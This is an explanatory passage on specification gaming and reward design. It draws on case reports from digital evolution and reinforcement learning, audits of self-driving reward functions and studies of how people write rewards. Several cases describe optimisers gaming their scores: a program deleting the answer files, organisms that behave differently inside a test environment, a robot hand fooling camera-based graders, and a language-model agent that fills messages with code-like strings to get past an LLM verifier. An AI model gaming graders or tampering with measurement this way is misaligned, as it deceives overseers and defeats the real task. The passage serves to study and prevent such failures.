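Another reply is that training might eventually produce a policy that works out what the score will favour and does that. If training is long and varied enough, it will include many situations where a simple rule, such as following the expert or sucking at dark patches, loses reward. The algorithm weakens the rule each time, while a policy that works out what the score will favour would earn more reward in all of those situations. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens, and the answer may differ between a small grid world and a large language model that has read about how developers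 train and test such models.

The argument also gives little reason to worry less about badly specified rewards. A cleaner that has stumbled on dumping dirt will keep doing it because the algorithm reinforced that behaviour, whether or not the cleaner has any concept of points. What the cleaner pursues matters mainly in situations that training did not cover.

### Telling the faults apart

A designer who has an agent's scores on both the training objective and the performance metric can often find the source of a failure by comparing them. The two scores may be on different scales, so the designer needs reference points to judge whether each is high or low. The scores of a random policy and a known good policy are usually enough.

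| Training score | Metric score | Likely fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Weak search, or an objective too sparse to learn from | The robot that needs 20 correct moves |
| High | Low | The training objective | The agent pacing in the corridor |
| Low | High | A surrogate that undervalues good behaviour | Classifier A |
| High in training, low in new situations | High in training, low in new situations | What the system learned | The agent that follows the anti-expert |
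| High | High, but the people affected are unhappy | The performance metric | A cleaner that is thorough and very noisy |

The most useful further check is to score a known good policy on the training objective. In the corridor, a person could steer the agent straight to the goal, which earns 15, while pacing earns 50. The objective ranks the two policies the wrong way round, so a stronger optimiser would only make the behaviour worse. If the good policy had earned more than the trained one, the objective would have ranked that pair correctly, and the search would be the first thing to check. Even then, a different reward may be the easiest fix, as it was for the bird that could not see its worms.

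Tracking both scores throughout training also helps. If both rise at first and the metric then falls while the training score keeps rising, the training score was a useful proxy that was optimised for too long. A designer who looks only at the final scores may discard a reward that would have worked well with less training.

A system can score low in new situations because its skills fail there or because it learned the wrong goal. Scores alone don't show which, so someone has to watch what the system does. If it fumbles, it probably needs more practice in such situations. If it smoothly and persistently does something else, the designer should look for a rule that would have earned the same reward in training, and then build situations where that rule no longer earns it.

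The firm can't detect a fault in the metric itself from either score. The noisy cleaner scores well on both, so the firm will find out about the noise only if it asks the owners.

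## Case reports: optimisers that met the score and missed the goal

Researchers have seen many real optimisers behave much like the hypothetical textbook vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects such stories from researchers in digital evolution, in which a program copies candidate designs with random changes, scores them and breeds from the best. Most of the stories had previously spread only by word of mouth.

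In some cases the score left out something that mattered. In others the score was sensible, but a program calculated it wrongly, the simulated physics was wrong, or the optimiser could interfere with the measurement.

### Scores that left something out

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that drove their joints. He wanted creatures that could travel over land, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over a simulated lifetime of ten seconds. He hoped for legs or a snake-like wriggle, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel a little further.

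Falling is an easy way to move. If a tower's centre of gravity is 5 metres up, toppling moves it about 5 metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over ten seconds and takes no coordination. No creature had to lift itself to that height, because each began the test already standing. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring, so that any that would fall had already done so.

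Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. The usual result was a creature about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it was a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that started lowest, so that a motionless tower would score nothing. Some of the new creatures were still very tall, and scored nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air. A pole a metre long can score almost a metre this way without jumping.

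A stricter score would be the height above the ground of whichever body part is lowest at that moment. Neither the tower nor the pole would score well. But a tall creature still could, by quickly pulling up its legs and dropping, so the score would also need a limit on body height.

GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution, has also produced candidates that met the metric but not the goal. The user supplies a set of tests, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. In another project, the researchers capped the processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever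 and so used no processor time.

Lehman and colleagues explain that people write such tests with human programmers in mind, who already know that a sorted list should contain the same numbers as the unsorted one. The fitness function had to include a test for this. The researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

Experts in other fields also leave out what they take for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues applied an evolutionary algorithm to a lens-design problem for which an earlier optimiser had found two families of solutions, both thought likely to be the best possible. The evolved design outperformed them by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had thought to set a maximum thickness, which would have excluded the design.

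OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, but never finished its race. Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress round the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

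The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It kept circling the lagoon, timing its laps to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, describes the boat's points as a shaping reward, but in OpenAI's own account they were just the game's score. The difference affects the remedy, because a potential-based bonus for targets would have been harmless if the agent had also earned a reward for finishing, but there was no such reward. OpenAI suggested imitating human players, having people rate the agent's play, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but did not report fixing the boat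 with any of these methods.

### A score that the computer got wrong

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to write control software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier. In his simulation, a landing aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. The aircraft had to stop quickly but smoothly, so the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

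The score was sound in principle, but the arithmetic used to calculate it was faulty. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number too large for that space can roll over to zero, as a mileage counter does after its last 9. The evolved software braked so hard that the calculated force sometimes rolled over in this way. Zero force implied zero stress, so a dangerously hard landing earned a perfect score.

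Feldt first looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm and found none. The episode gave him the idea of deliberately using evolution to find software faults. Lehman and colleagues credit that work with helping to start a branch of software engineering.

A team at the University of Freiburg, also using an evolutionary method, found two scoring faults in the Atari game Qbert. In one, the agent lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awards points for the dead enemy but doesn't take away a life, so the agent can repeat this until time runs out. In the other, a particular sequence of moves on the first level leaves the platforms blinking. The next level never starts, and the agent collects points while wandering around. This raised the best score by any algorithm from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

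### Simulators that departed from physics

William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like the hollow cage called a buckyball. His algorithm scored each arrangement by its energy, with lower scores being better. The physicists calculated the energy with a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The best-scoring arrangement the algorithm found had all the atoms at the same point. Real atoms can't do this, but the model allowed it and gave it a very low energy.

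The physicists wanted to know why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, while Punch's team questioned why the model allowed it. The physicists then changed the model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same position. The next results also had very low energies but broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

A model can be accurate for every arrangement a physicist would think to try and badly wrong for others. A search for the lowest energy leaves the plausible arrangements and ends up wherever the model's errors make the energy look lowest.

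Sims had similar trouble when he evolved swimmers. His simulator moved time forward in small steps, using a simple method that was accurate for ordinary movement but built up errors when something moved fast. Some creatures twitched small parts of their bodies very quickly, and the errors pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, and the robots evolved to have only a few cells. Between steps, the bottom of the robot sank into the ground, and the simulator pushed it out hard enough to make the robot vibrate its way along. The team fixed this by damping contact with the ground, setting a minimum body size and changing how the simulator chose its time steps.

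Krakovna and colleagues argue that these problems can also arise outside simulators, because a simulator bug is only one kind of false assumption. For example, the designers of a traffic management system might assume, without ever thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. A capable enough agent could find one.

### Measurements that the optimiser could alter

In some GenProg experiments, the correct output for each test was stored in a text file, and a candidate program scored higher the more closely its output matched that target file. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted all the target files when it ran. The test function gave a perfect score when there was no file to compare with, so every other candidate in the population benefited too.

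Krakovna and colleagues call it *reward tampering* when an agent interferes with whatever represents its objective in the world, such as a reward function on a computer or the preferences in a person's head. They note that designers commonly assume an agent can't affect its own task specification, which is true in a sealed simulator but not outside one. As the deleted files show, the assumption can fail even on an ordinary computer if the candidate programs can write to the disk that holds the answers.

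Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report a case involving a language model in *Gaia2*, a set of tasks from Meta in which a model acts as an assistant on a simulated phone with email, chats, a calendar and other apps. The grader, called the verifier, compares every action that changes something with a reference solution. Some details, such as which email the assistant replies to, must match exactly. For free text, the verifier uses a second language model to judge whether the assistant's version is equivalent to the reference.

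The researchers trained an agent using the verifier's verdict as the reward. Some tasks only required the agent to look something up, so the verifier checked a single action, the message giving the user the answer. On these tasks the agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complex strings of what looked like computer code. In one example, it had to find the person with whom the user had the most calendar events. It wrote that it could now count the events, then produced a long series of nested conditions instead of a name, and the verifier accepted the message.

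Froger and colleagues conclude that such messages overwhelmed the judge. They added another check on message style, identical for every task, which stopped the exploit in later training runs. The agent had succeeded by controlling the text that the judge read, without changing the judge itself, whereas GenProg's candidate had in effect changed the answer key.

They also tested the verifier on 450 runs labelled by hand. It agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it passed were real successes. But those runs came from various models doing the tasks in the ordinary way. Training against a verifier effectively searches for anything it wrongly accepts, so a weakness that almost never appears in ordinary runs can dominate the trained agent's behaviour.

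Optimisers can also fool human graders. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

### Which optimisers do this

Most of these faults turned up in evolutionary experiments, largely because Lehman and colleagues asked only people who work on evolution. The faults don't depend on evolution, because a score depends on behaviour. Sims's creatures would have earned the same score for falling over whatever method had produced them.

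Different methods have produced similar results when their metrics had similar faults. The boat agent, trained by reinforcement learning, and the Qbert agent, trained by evolution, both found a place to collect points indefinitely without getting any further in the game. GenProg produced an empty list and the Gaia2 agent sent a message with no content, and graders accepted both.

The method affects which behaviours an optimiser tries. Atari games are a standard benchmark for learning algorithms, yet judging by the previous record on Qbert, the other algorithms had all missed the blinking platforms. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the specification, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted.

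What the optimiser controls probably matters more than either. Sims's creatures could exploit their height because evolution designed their bodies. If he had fixed the body and evolved only the network, evolution could not have produced the tall creatures that fell over. The boat agent could only drive the boat, so it could not edit its score, whereas GenProg wrote entire programs, which could delete files.

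### How well the repairs held

In several cases the first sign of trouble was a remarkably good score, such as Krcah's tenfold improvement or Feldt's instant success with heavy bombers, and someone then had to look at what the optimiser had done. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise people to watch their simulated solutions regularly and to look for exploits in their own set-ups as an adversary would.

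Once somebody notices the behaviour, a repair is usually easy to think of, and some repairs work the first time. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored the objects almost completely. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score perfectly by doing the opposite of whatever had last brought a reward. The score and the simulator were correct, but the training situations made a simpler rule work as well as the intended one, as they had for the agent that followed an expert round the coloured spheres. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

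Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for room, from evolving to copy themselves faster. In one attempt, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

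Ofria next gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved that could pass by chance. An organism that performs a speed-boosting task half of the time has a 50% chance of passing, and afterwards half of its kind copy faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

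Krcah's second score and the physicists' corrected model also failed, and Lehman and colleagues record no repair for the lens or the brake. Designers should close such loopholes, as people often say on hearing one of these stories, but the optimiser may then find another.

### Welcome surprises, and the term "reward hacking"

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. It raised that face by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it. The same kind of search also finds solutions that designers are glad to have. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage. They ran an evolutionary search in simulation for the fastest gait at every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. One combination was no contact for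 all six feet, which the team thought impossible. For that combination, the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

In both cases the optimiser satisfied the literal request by turning something over. The flipped block is a standard example of specification gaming, while Lehman and colleagues count elbow-walking as a legitimate solution. The difference is that the flipped block didn't give people the stack they needed, whereas Cully's team wanted as wide a range of gaits as possible, and elbow-walking added one it hadn't expected.

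Krakovna and colleagues place such results on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end. At the other end they put Move 37, which astonished experts when the program AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of result apart. They add that gaming is a good sign when researchers only want to know how good a learning algorithm is, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach the objective it was given.

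The same result can count as a valid solution or a failure, depending on its intended use. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. It did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it relied on quirks of that particular chip. Lehman and colleagues list it among the valid solutions, but a manufacturer who needed a thousand working copies would consider it a failure.

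Knox and colleagues object that the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" blame the agent. They prefer the term *learnable loopholes* and propose a test for them. The designer takes a trajectory that contains the unwanted behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and scores both versions. If the version with the unwanted behaviour scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. For the boat, the designer would compare a few more circuits of the lagoon with a run to the finishing line.

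The disagreement is mostly about words. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" freely but attribute the behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The objection is strongest for cases like Sims's creatures, which had no access to what he wanted beyond the score. It is weaker for the Gaia2 agent, which had the user's question in plain words and sent back a message that didn't answer it. Even there, the reward depended on the verifier, which accepted the message. The terms are now too common to avoid, and they do little harm as long as nobody concludes that the agent needs fixing rather than the task specification.

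### How the collections came about

Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for anecdotes and received 90 submissions. They chose 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand and good evidence that the events happened. However, Lehman and colleagues were looking for good stories, and not all of the 32 are failures. One group consists of welcome surprises and another of results that resemble something in biology.

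Victoria Krakovna, who led the DeepMind essay, keeps the other main collection, a public list. She started it in 2018 with 30 examples, and by the time of the essay she and her colleagues had about 60. Anyone can submit a case through a form, but she admits only behaviour that is clearly a hack, not results that are merely poor or surprising. She merged several earlier lists into hers, and Lehman's collection was one of her sources, so a case that appears in both his and hers counts only once.

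The collections show that this failure occurs in evolution and reinforcement learning, across games, robotics, optics, chemistry and software, and that it has surprised experienced researchers. They can't show how often it occurs, because Krakovna's list includes only failures and neither collection counts the projects in which the optimiser did what its designers intended. The list's growth from 30 to 60 entries may reflect more failures, more people using these methods or more people who had heard of the list.

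Many cases probably never reach any collection. Lehman and colleagues observe that papers normally present the final, successful experiment as if it had been the only one, so they leave out faulty fitness functions that were fixed along the way. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in published work on self-driving cars and suggest a similar explanation: designers tune their rewards by trial and error, and would probably have caught such loopholes before publication.

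Lehman and colleagues believe that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often because they selected for something other than what they meant to. Their impression draws on long experience, but they did not measure it. They suggest surveying practitioners about how often their results surprise them, though the answers would depend on what people remember and choose to report. To estimate how often scores go wrong, someone would have to choose a set of scores before knowing how any turned out, and then examine them all.

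## Audits of published reward functions and studies of the people who write them

Knox and colleagues audited the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They chose the papers by venue, not by whether the rewards had failed. They included all 13 papers on the subject that they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and added six from respected venues that specialise in driving.

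They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 papers and tried to reconstruct the full task in each: the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end an attempt. Only one paper gave all of this. For the other nine, they had to write to the researchers, so someone reading only the paper could not have known exactly what task the agents faced.

### Eight checks on a reward function

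Knox and colleagues applied eight simple checks. They treated a failure on any of the first four as a fault in the reward, and a failure on any of the last four as a reason to examine it more closely.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips the opposite way from almost everyone | 7 of 9 rewards |
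| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores parking even at a crash rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Learnable loopholes | Agents learn unwanted behaviour that raises their score | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill | No count |
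| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward until the agent did well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The reward shaping in these papers favoured habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking and steering straight, and one paper penalised changing lanes. These are decent rules of thumb, but each is wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

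Knox and colleagues closely examined ten papers, including eight of the 13 with shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping would. Only one discussed a harmful effect. It reported that a car trained in a racing game did not take the best path round the track, partly because the reward kept pulling it back to the centre.

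Legitimate parts of a reward can also discourage the right action at times. A penalty for using fuel discourages a car from accelerating, even to avoid a collision. But people do want to save fuel, and if the weights are right, the saving will never outweigh a crash. By contrast, nobody wants a car to be in the centre of its lane for its own sake, so a car that gives up safety to stay there has only made the trip worse.

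Deciding what counts as shaping still takes judgement. Knox and colleagues did not include two further papers among the 13 because they could see arguments for and against calling their rewards shaped. One of the two used a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane, which is required by law in some US states and only a habit in others.

### A crash that outscores a parked car

The second check compares a reward function's scores for two imaginary cases. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the second, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues could estimate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

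Here are their estimates for four of the nine, with a successful trip for comparison:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA, an open driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, a system that also learns from human driving | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Crossing a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gives one point for each metre of progress and takes away 0.00002 points if the car is a total wreck, so the penalty for destroying the car equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. In CIRL, a car that hits a pedestrian loses 100 points, but at 60 km/h it earns 60 points every tenth of a second and makes up the penalty in less than two tenths of a second. The problem is easy to miss in the formula until somebody adds up the reward for a whole trip.

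In the first three rows, arriving scores about twice as much as crashing, so the reward favours steering round an obstacle where possible. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more dangerous case, in which a stationary object blocks the car's path. If the car loses points for every moment without progress, a long enough wait will lose it more points than a collision, so driving into the object becomes the better choice.

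Knox and colleagues had to assume some values to get these numbers, such as a 1 km trip where a paper gave no length. This assumption doesn't affect the ranking for CARLA, because a crash after more than a few metres always scores above zero. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. Discounting from the start of a trip would make a later crash count for even less. Of the seven failures, the racing game deserves more leniency because real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

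### How much risk a reward allows

The other two rewards rank the parked car above the crash, as they should, but they could still allow too much risk. The third check finds the chance of success at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected score. The same calculation gave a parked car its utility in the discussion of von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

Suppose that arriving scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and crashing scores −5. If p is the chance of arriving, the two choices are equal when

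0 = 10p − 5(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3

A car that crashes on two trips in three scores the same as one that never moves, and any safer car scores higher. If each trip is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, three trips cover 2 km with two crashes, or one crash per kilometre. The designer would have to raise the penalty from 5 to 99,990 for driving to break even at one crash in 10,000 trips.

The junction reward in the table above gives 1 point for getting across, takes away 10 for a collision and charges 0.01 for each step of a fifth of a second. Waiting until the 20-second time limit therefore costs 1 point. The two choices are equal at

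p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.83

so this reward allows a crash on about one crossing in six. The same researchers gave their agent 60 seconds at junctions where it could not see clearly. Waiting then costs 3 points, and if a crossing still takes four seconds, the reward allows a crash on about one crossing in three. The time limit changes how much danger the reward allows, which is a good reason for papers to report it.

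To compare these results with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted them into kilometres per collision. The junction reward allows one collision every 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine, from a system for driving through crowds, allows one every 1.02 km. As a human benchmark, they took the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, then multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. Society lets teenagers drive sober but not drunk, so the collision rate it tolerates should lie between the two. Even the strictest reward allows collisions 2,000 times as often as they estimated for drunk teenagers.

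The benchmark is rough because police reports miss many minor collisions, and human drivers cover most of their distance on easier roads than a 20-metre junction crossing or a 40-metre map full of pedestrians. But a factor of 2,000 is large enough to allow for such differences. More importantly, the figure is the crash rate above which parking earns more reward than driving, and a trained car may drive much more safely than that.

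### Would a heavier penalty stop the car from learning?

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. An agent that is still learning crashes often, and if the penalty is very large, it may correctly learn that, at its current skill, staying parked scores better than driving. It then stays parked and never improves. With the penalty of 99,990 from the example above, an agent that crashes on every second trip would average about −50,000 a trip, compared with 0 for staying parked.

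Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but do not think it justifies a lenient reward. The penalty an agent can tolerate depends on how well it already drives, so no fixed low penalty will be right throughout training. The true reward describes the task, which doesn't change as the agent improves. They suggest starting with an agent that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a low crash penalty and raising it in stages to its true value, so that the leniency is a temporary form of shaping.

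This answers the objection in principle. Whether it works in practice is an empirical question, and they list a demonstration as a task for future research.

A heavier penalty would also fix only one term. Knox and colleagues tried to write some of the others and quickly ran into problems. The obvious measure of progress is the share of the route covered. By that measure, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most commuters would much prefer the second. Breaking the law is also hard to score, because its consequences include fines, lost time and sometimes prison, which have no obvious common unit.

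They suggest expressing every term in money, which would at least give them all the same unit. Governments already do this for small risks of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life, which means that reducing one person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1,160. A designer who used that figure would be choosing the penalty for a fatal crash deliberately.

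In a later review, Abouelazm and colleagues sorted driving rewards into terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and found similar weaknesses. Many papers subtract a fixed amount for any collision, so a slow bump gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine of the papers leave out comfort. Some measure progress by speed or distance travelled, which rewards a car even when it drives away from its destination. The review does not score whole trips, so it can't confirm the proportion of rewards that favour a crash, but it suggests that the earlier audit's findings were not due only to an unlucky choice of papers.

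### How practitioners arrive at a reward

All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues worked in much the same way. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied.

Booth and colleagues asked 24 practitioners, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year, about their most recent one. The respondents came from two large companies' AI research divisions and two American universities. Twenty-two had refined the reward by trial and error. Eighteen judged it by watching the agent after training. Only two scored example trajectories, which is enough to check whether a reward ranks a crash above staying parked.

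In the survey, seven of the 24 respondents said they had seen their agent exploit a loophole in the reward and had changed the reward to remove it. The respondents were few and had volunteered, so the survey can't reliably show how common loopholes are, but it suggests that they are a routine part of writing reward functions.

Thirteen respondents had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving. Knox and colleagues think this is a mistake if the reward is supposed to define the task, because the designer is then changing the problem to suit the solution. They see no harm in tuning a separate shaping reward, or in correcting the true reward when the designer learns something new about the task from an agent's behaviour.

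A reward tuned on one learner may also not suit another. Booth and colleagues showed this in Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world where an agent scores by eating but can't eat while thirsty. They gave each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst one of nine values between −1 and 1, then dropped the rewards that obviously favoured standing at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward, ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate, then changed one setting and ranked them again.

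They compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 54% of pairs of rewards, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some disagreement is to be expected here because the discount factor helps define the goal. A meal ten steps away keeps 90% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99 but only 11% with 0.8. The speed of learning does not alter the goal, yet changing it gave a tau of only 0.11.

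Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 rewards that people had written. Five of the six pairs of algorithms gave values between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth gave 0.25. For both algorithms in the sixth pair, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself, without shaping.

The most dramatic examples call for some caution. In a million steps of training, one reward produced 232,055 steps without hunger under one algorithm and only 107 under another. Booth and colleagues picked this reward because the gap was so large. In 30 further runs, the better algorithm's average fell to between about 95,000 and 183,000, so part of the original gap was luck, but a large difference remained.

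### Thirty experts and a small grid

The 107 rewards came from an experiment by Booth and colleagues, who watched 30 people try to solve Hungry-Thirsty. Seventeen were PhD students, one was a postdoctoral researcher and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates. All had used or studied reinforcement learning, though some were arguably not experts. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could earn a bonus if the resulting agent ranked in the top ten. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain metric of one point for each step without hunger, but 97% of the participants shaped their reward anyway.

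To test a submitted reward, the researchers computed the best policy for it and checked whether an agent following that policy ate as much as one following the best policy for the true metric. This distinguishes a faulty reward from a weak learning algorithm. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. Participants knew that the corners would vary, so the other 16 rewards (53%) failed to describe the task.

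The participants' comments help explain why. Most participants (83%) set the values by asking how good each condition was in itself. This gives 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, about −1 to being both, and something in between to the other two conditions. It is a sensible way to rank the conditions, but a learning algorithm adds up the rewards over all future steps, so a mildly good condition that can last indefinitely may beat an excellent one that takes effort to reach. Only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating.

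One participant submitted these values:

| Agent's condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that each drink lasts exactly ten steps. If the food is three steps from the water, an agent can walk there, eat seven times, walk back thirsty and drink again. This earns 8.85 points in 14 steps, or 0.63 a step. Staying at the water and drinking continually earns only 0.5 a step, so the agent does better by going to eat. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has time for only one meal before it gets thirsty. The round trip then earns 5.55 points in 20 steps, or 0.28 a step, so the agent does better by staying at the water and going hungry.

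The driving rewards in the audit contain the same mistake. A penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian seems large enough to anyone comparing single steps, because one step at full speed earns 60 points.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants overfitted their reward, meaning they tuned it too closely to their own algorithm or settings. This figure covers only the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. The researchers trained agents again with every reward these participants had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22, at least one discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one under at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that led to 138,092 steps without hunger and submitted one that led to 1,031.

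This is weaker evidence than the 53%. A discarded reward counted as clearly better if it led to 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts, or four more per 200-step attempt. The test also ignored the participant's own algorithm and settings, so a reward fitted too closely to them can't be distinguished from one that was simply a poor choice. The computer comparisons are better evidence that rewards often fail to transfer.

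To address both problems, Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one as a setting that helps the algorithm learn.

### Non-experts, rewards and goals

Beginners might be expected to make more of these mistakes than trained people do, but fewer when they can give instructions in a more familiar way. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with people they recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched a video of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks or a self-driving car collecting a passenger, then specified that behaviour in two ways. They specified it as a goal by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward by filling in a table with points for taking each action while a given fact was true.

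In the main test, 15 people did this for all three tasks. They got 46.7% of the rewards right and 17.8% of the goals. A common mistake with goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through the task. For example, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve.

When Rani and colleagues changed the videos to show when each fact stopped being true, five new participants got 73.3% of the goals and 66.7% of the rewards right. In a third version, with 15 people and a simpler kind of reward, both figures were 66.7%. Another group read a specification and chose which of three videos matched it, and they were right 93.3% of the time for goals and 91.1% for rewards. Participants still greatly preferred goals. In the main test, they took about 80% longer to write rewards than goals and found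 rewards harder work.

Non-experts wrote rewards about as well as they wrote goals, but more than half of their rewards in the main test were wrong. The marking was also lenient, since a reward counted as correct if no other behaviour scored higher than the one in the video, even if another scored just as high. Such ties occurred in 8.9% of all the rewards.

These results are compatible with what Booth and colleagues found, because the tasks were different. The non-experts saw the desired behaviour and had to reproduce it from one starting point, in a deterministic world where agents could not get stuck in loops. The experts had to write a reward that worked wherever the food and water were, for an agent that got thirsty at random and could collect points by standing still for 200 steps. Judging conditions one at a time does little harm in the non-experts' type of task but a lot in the experts'.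 Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that they may not apply in more complex settings.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Many of the experts' rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others. This suggests that a machine could instead treat a reward as a clue to what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues turned this idea into a method in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017).

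Their example is a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, and writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises crossing grass. The reward has no penalty for lava, so if the robot later comes across some and follows the reward literally, it may drive straight in.

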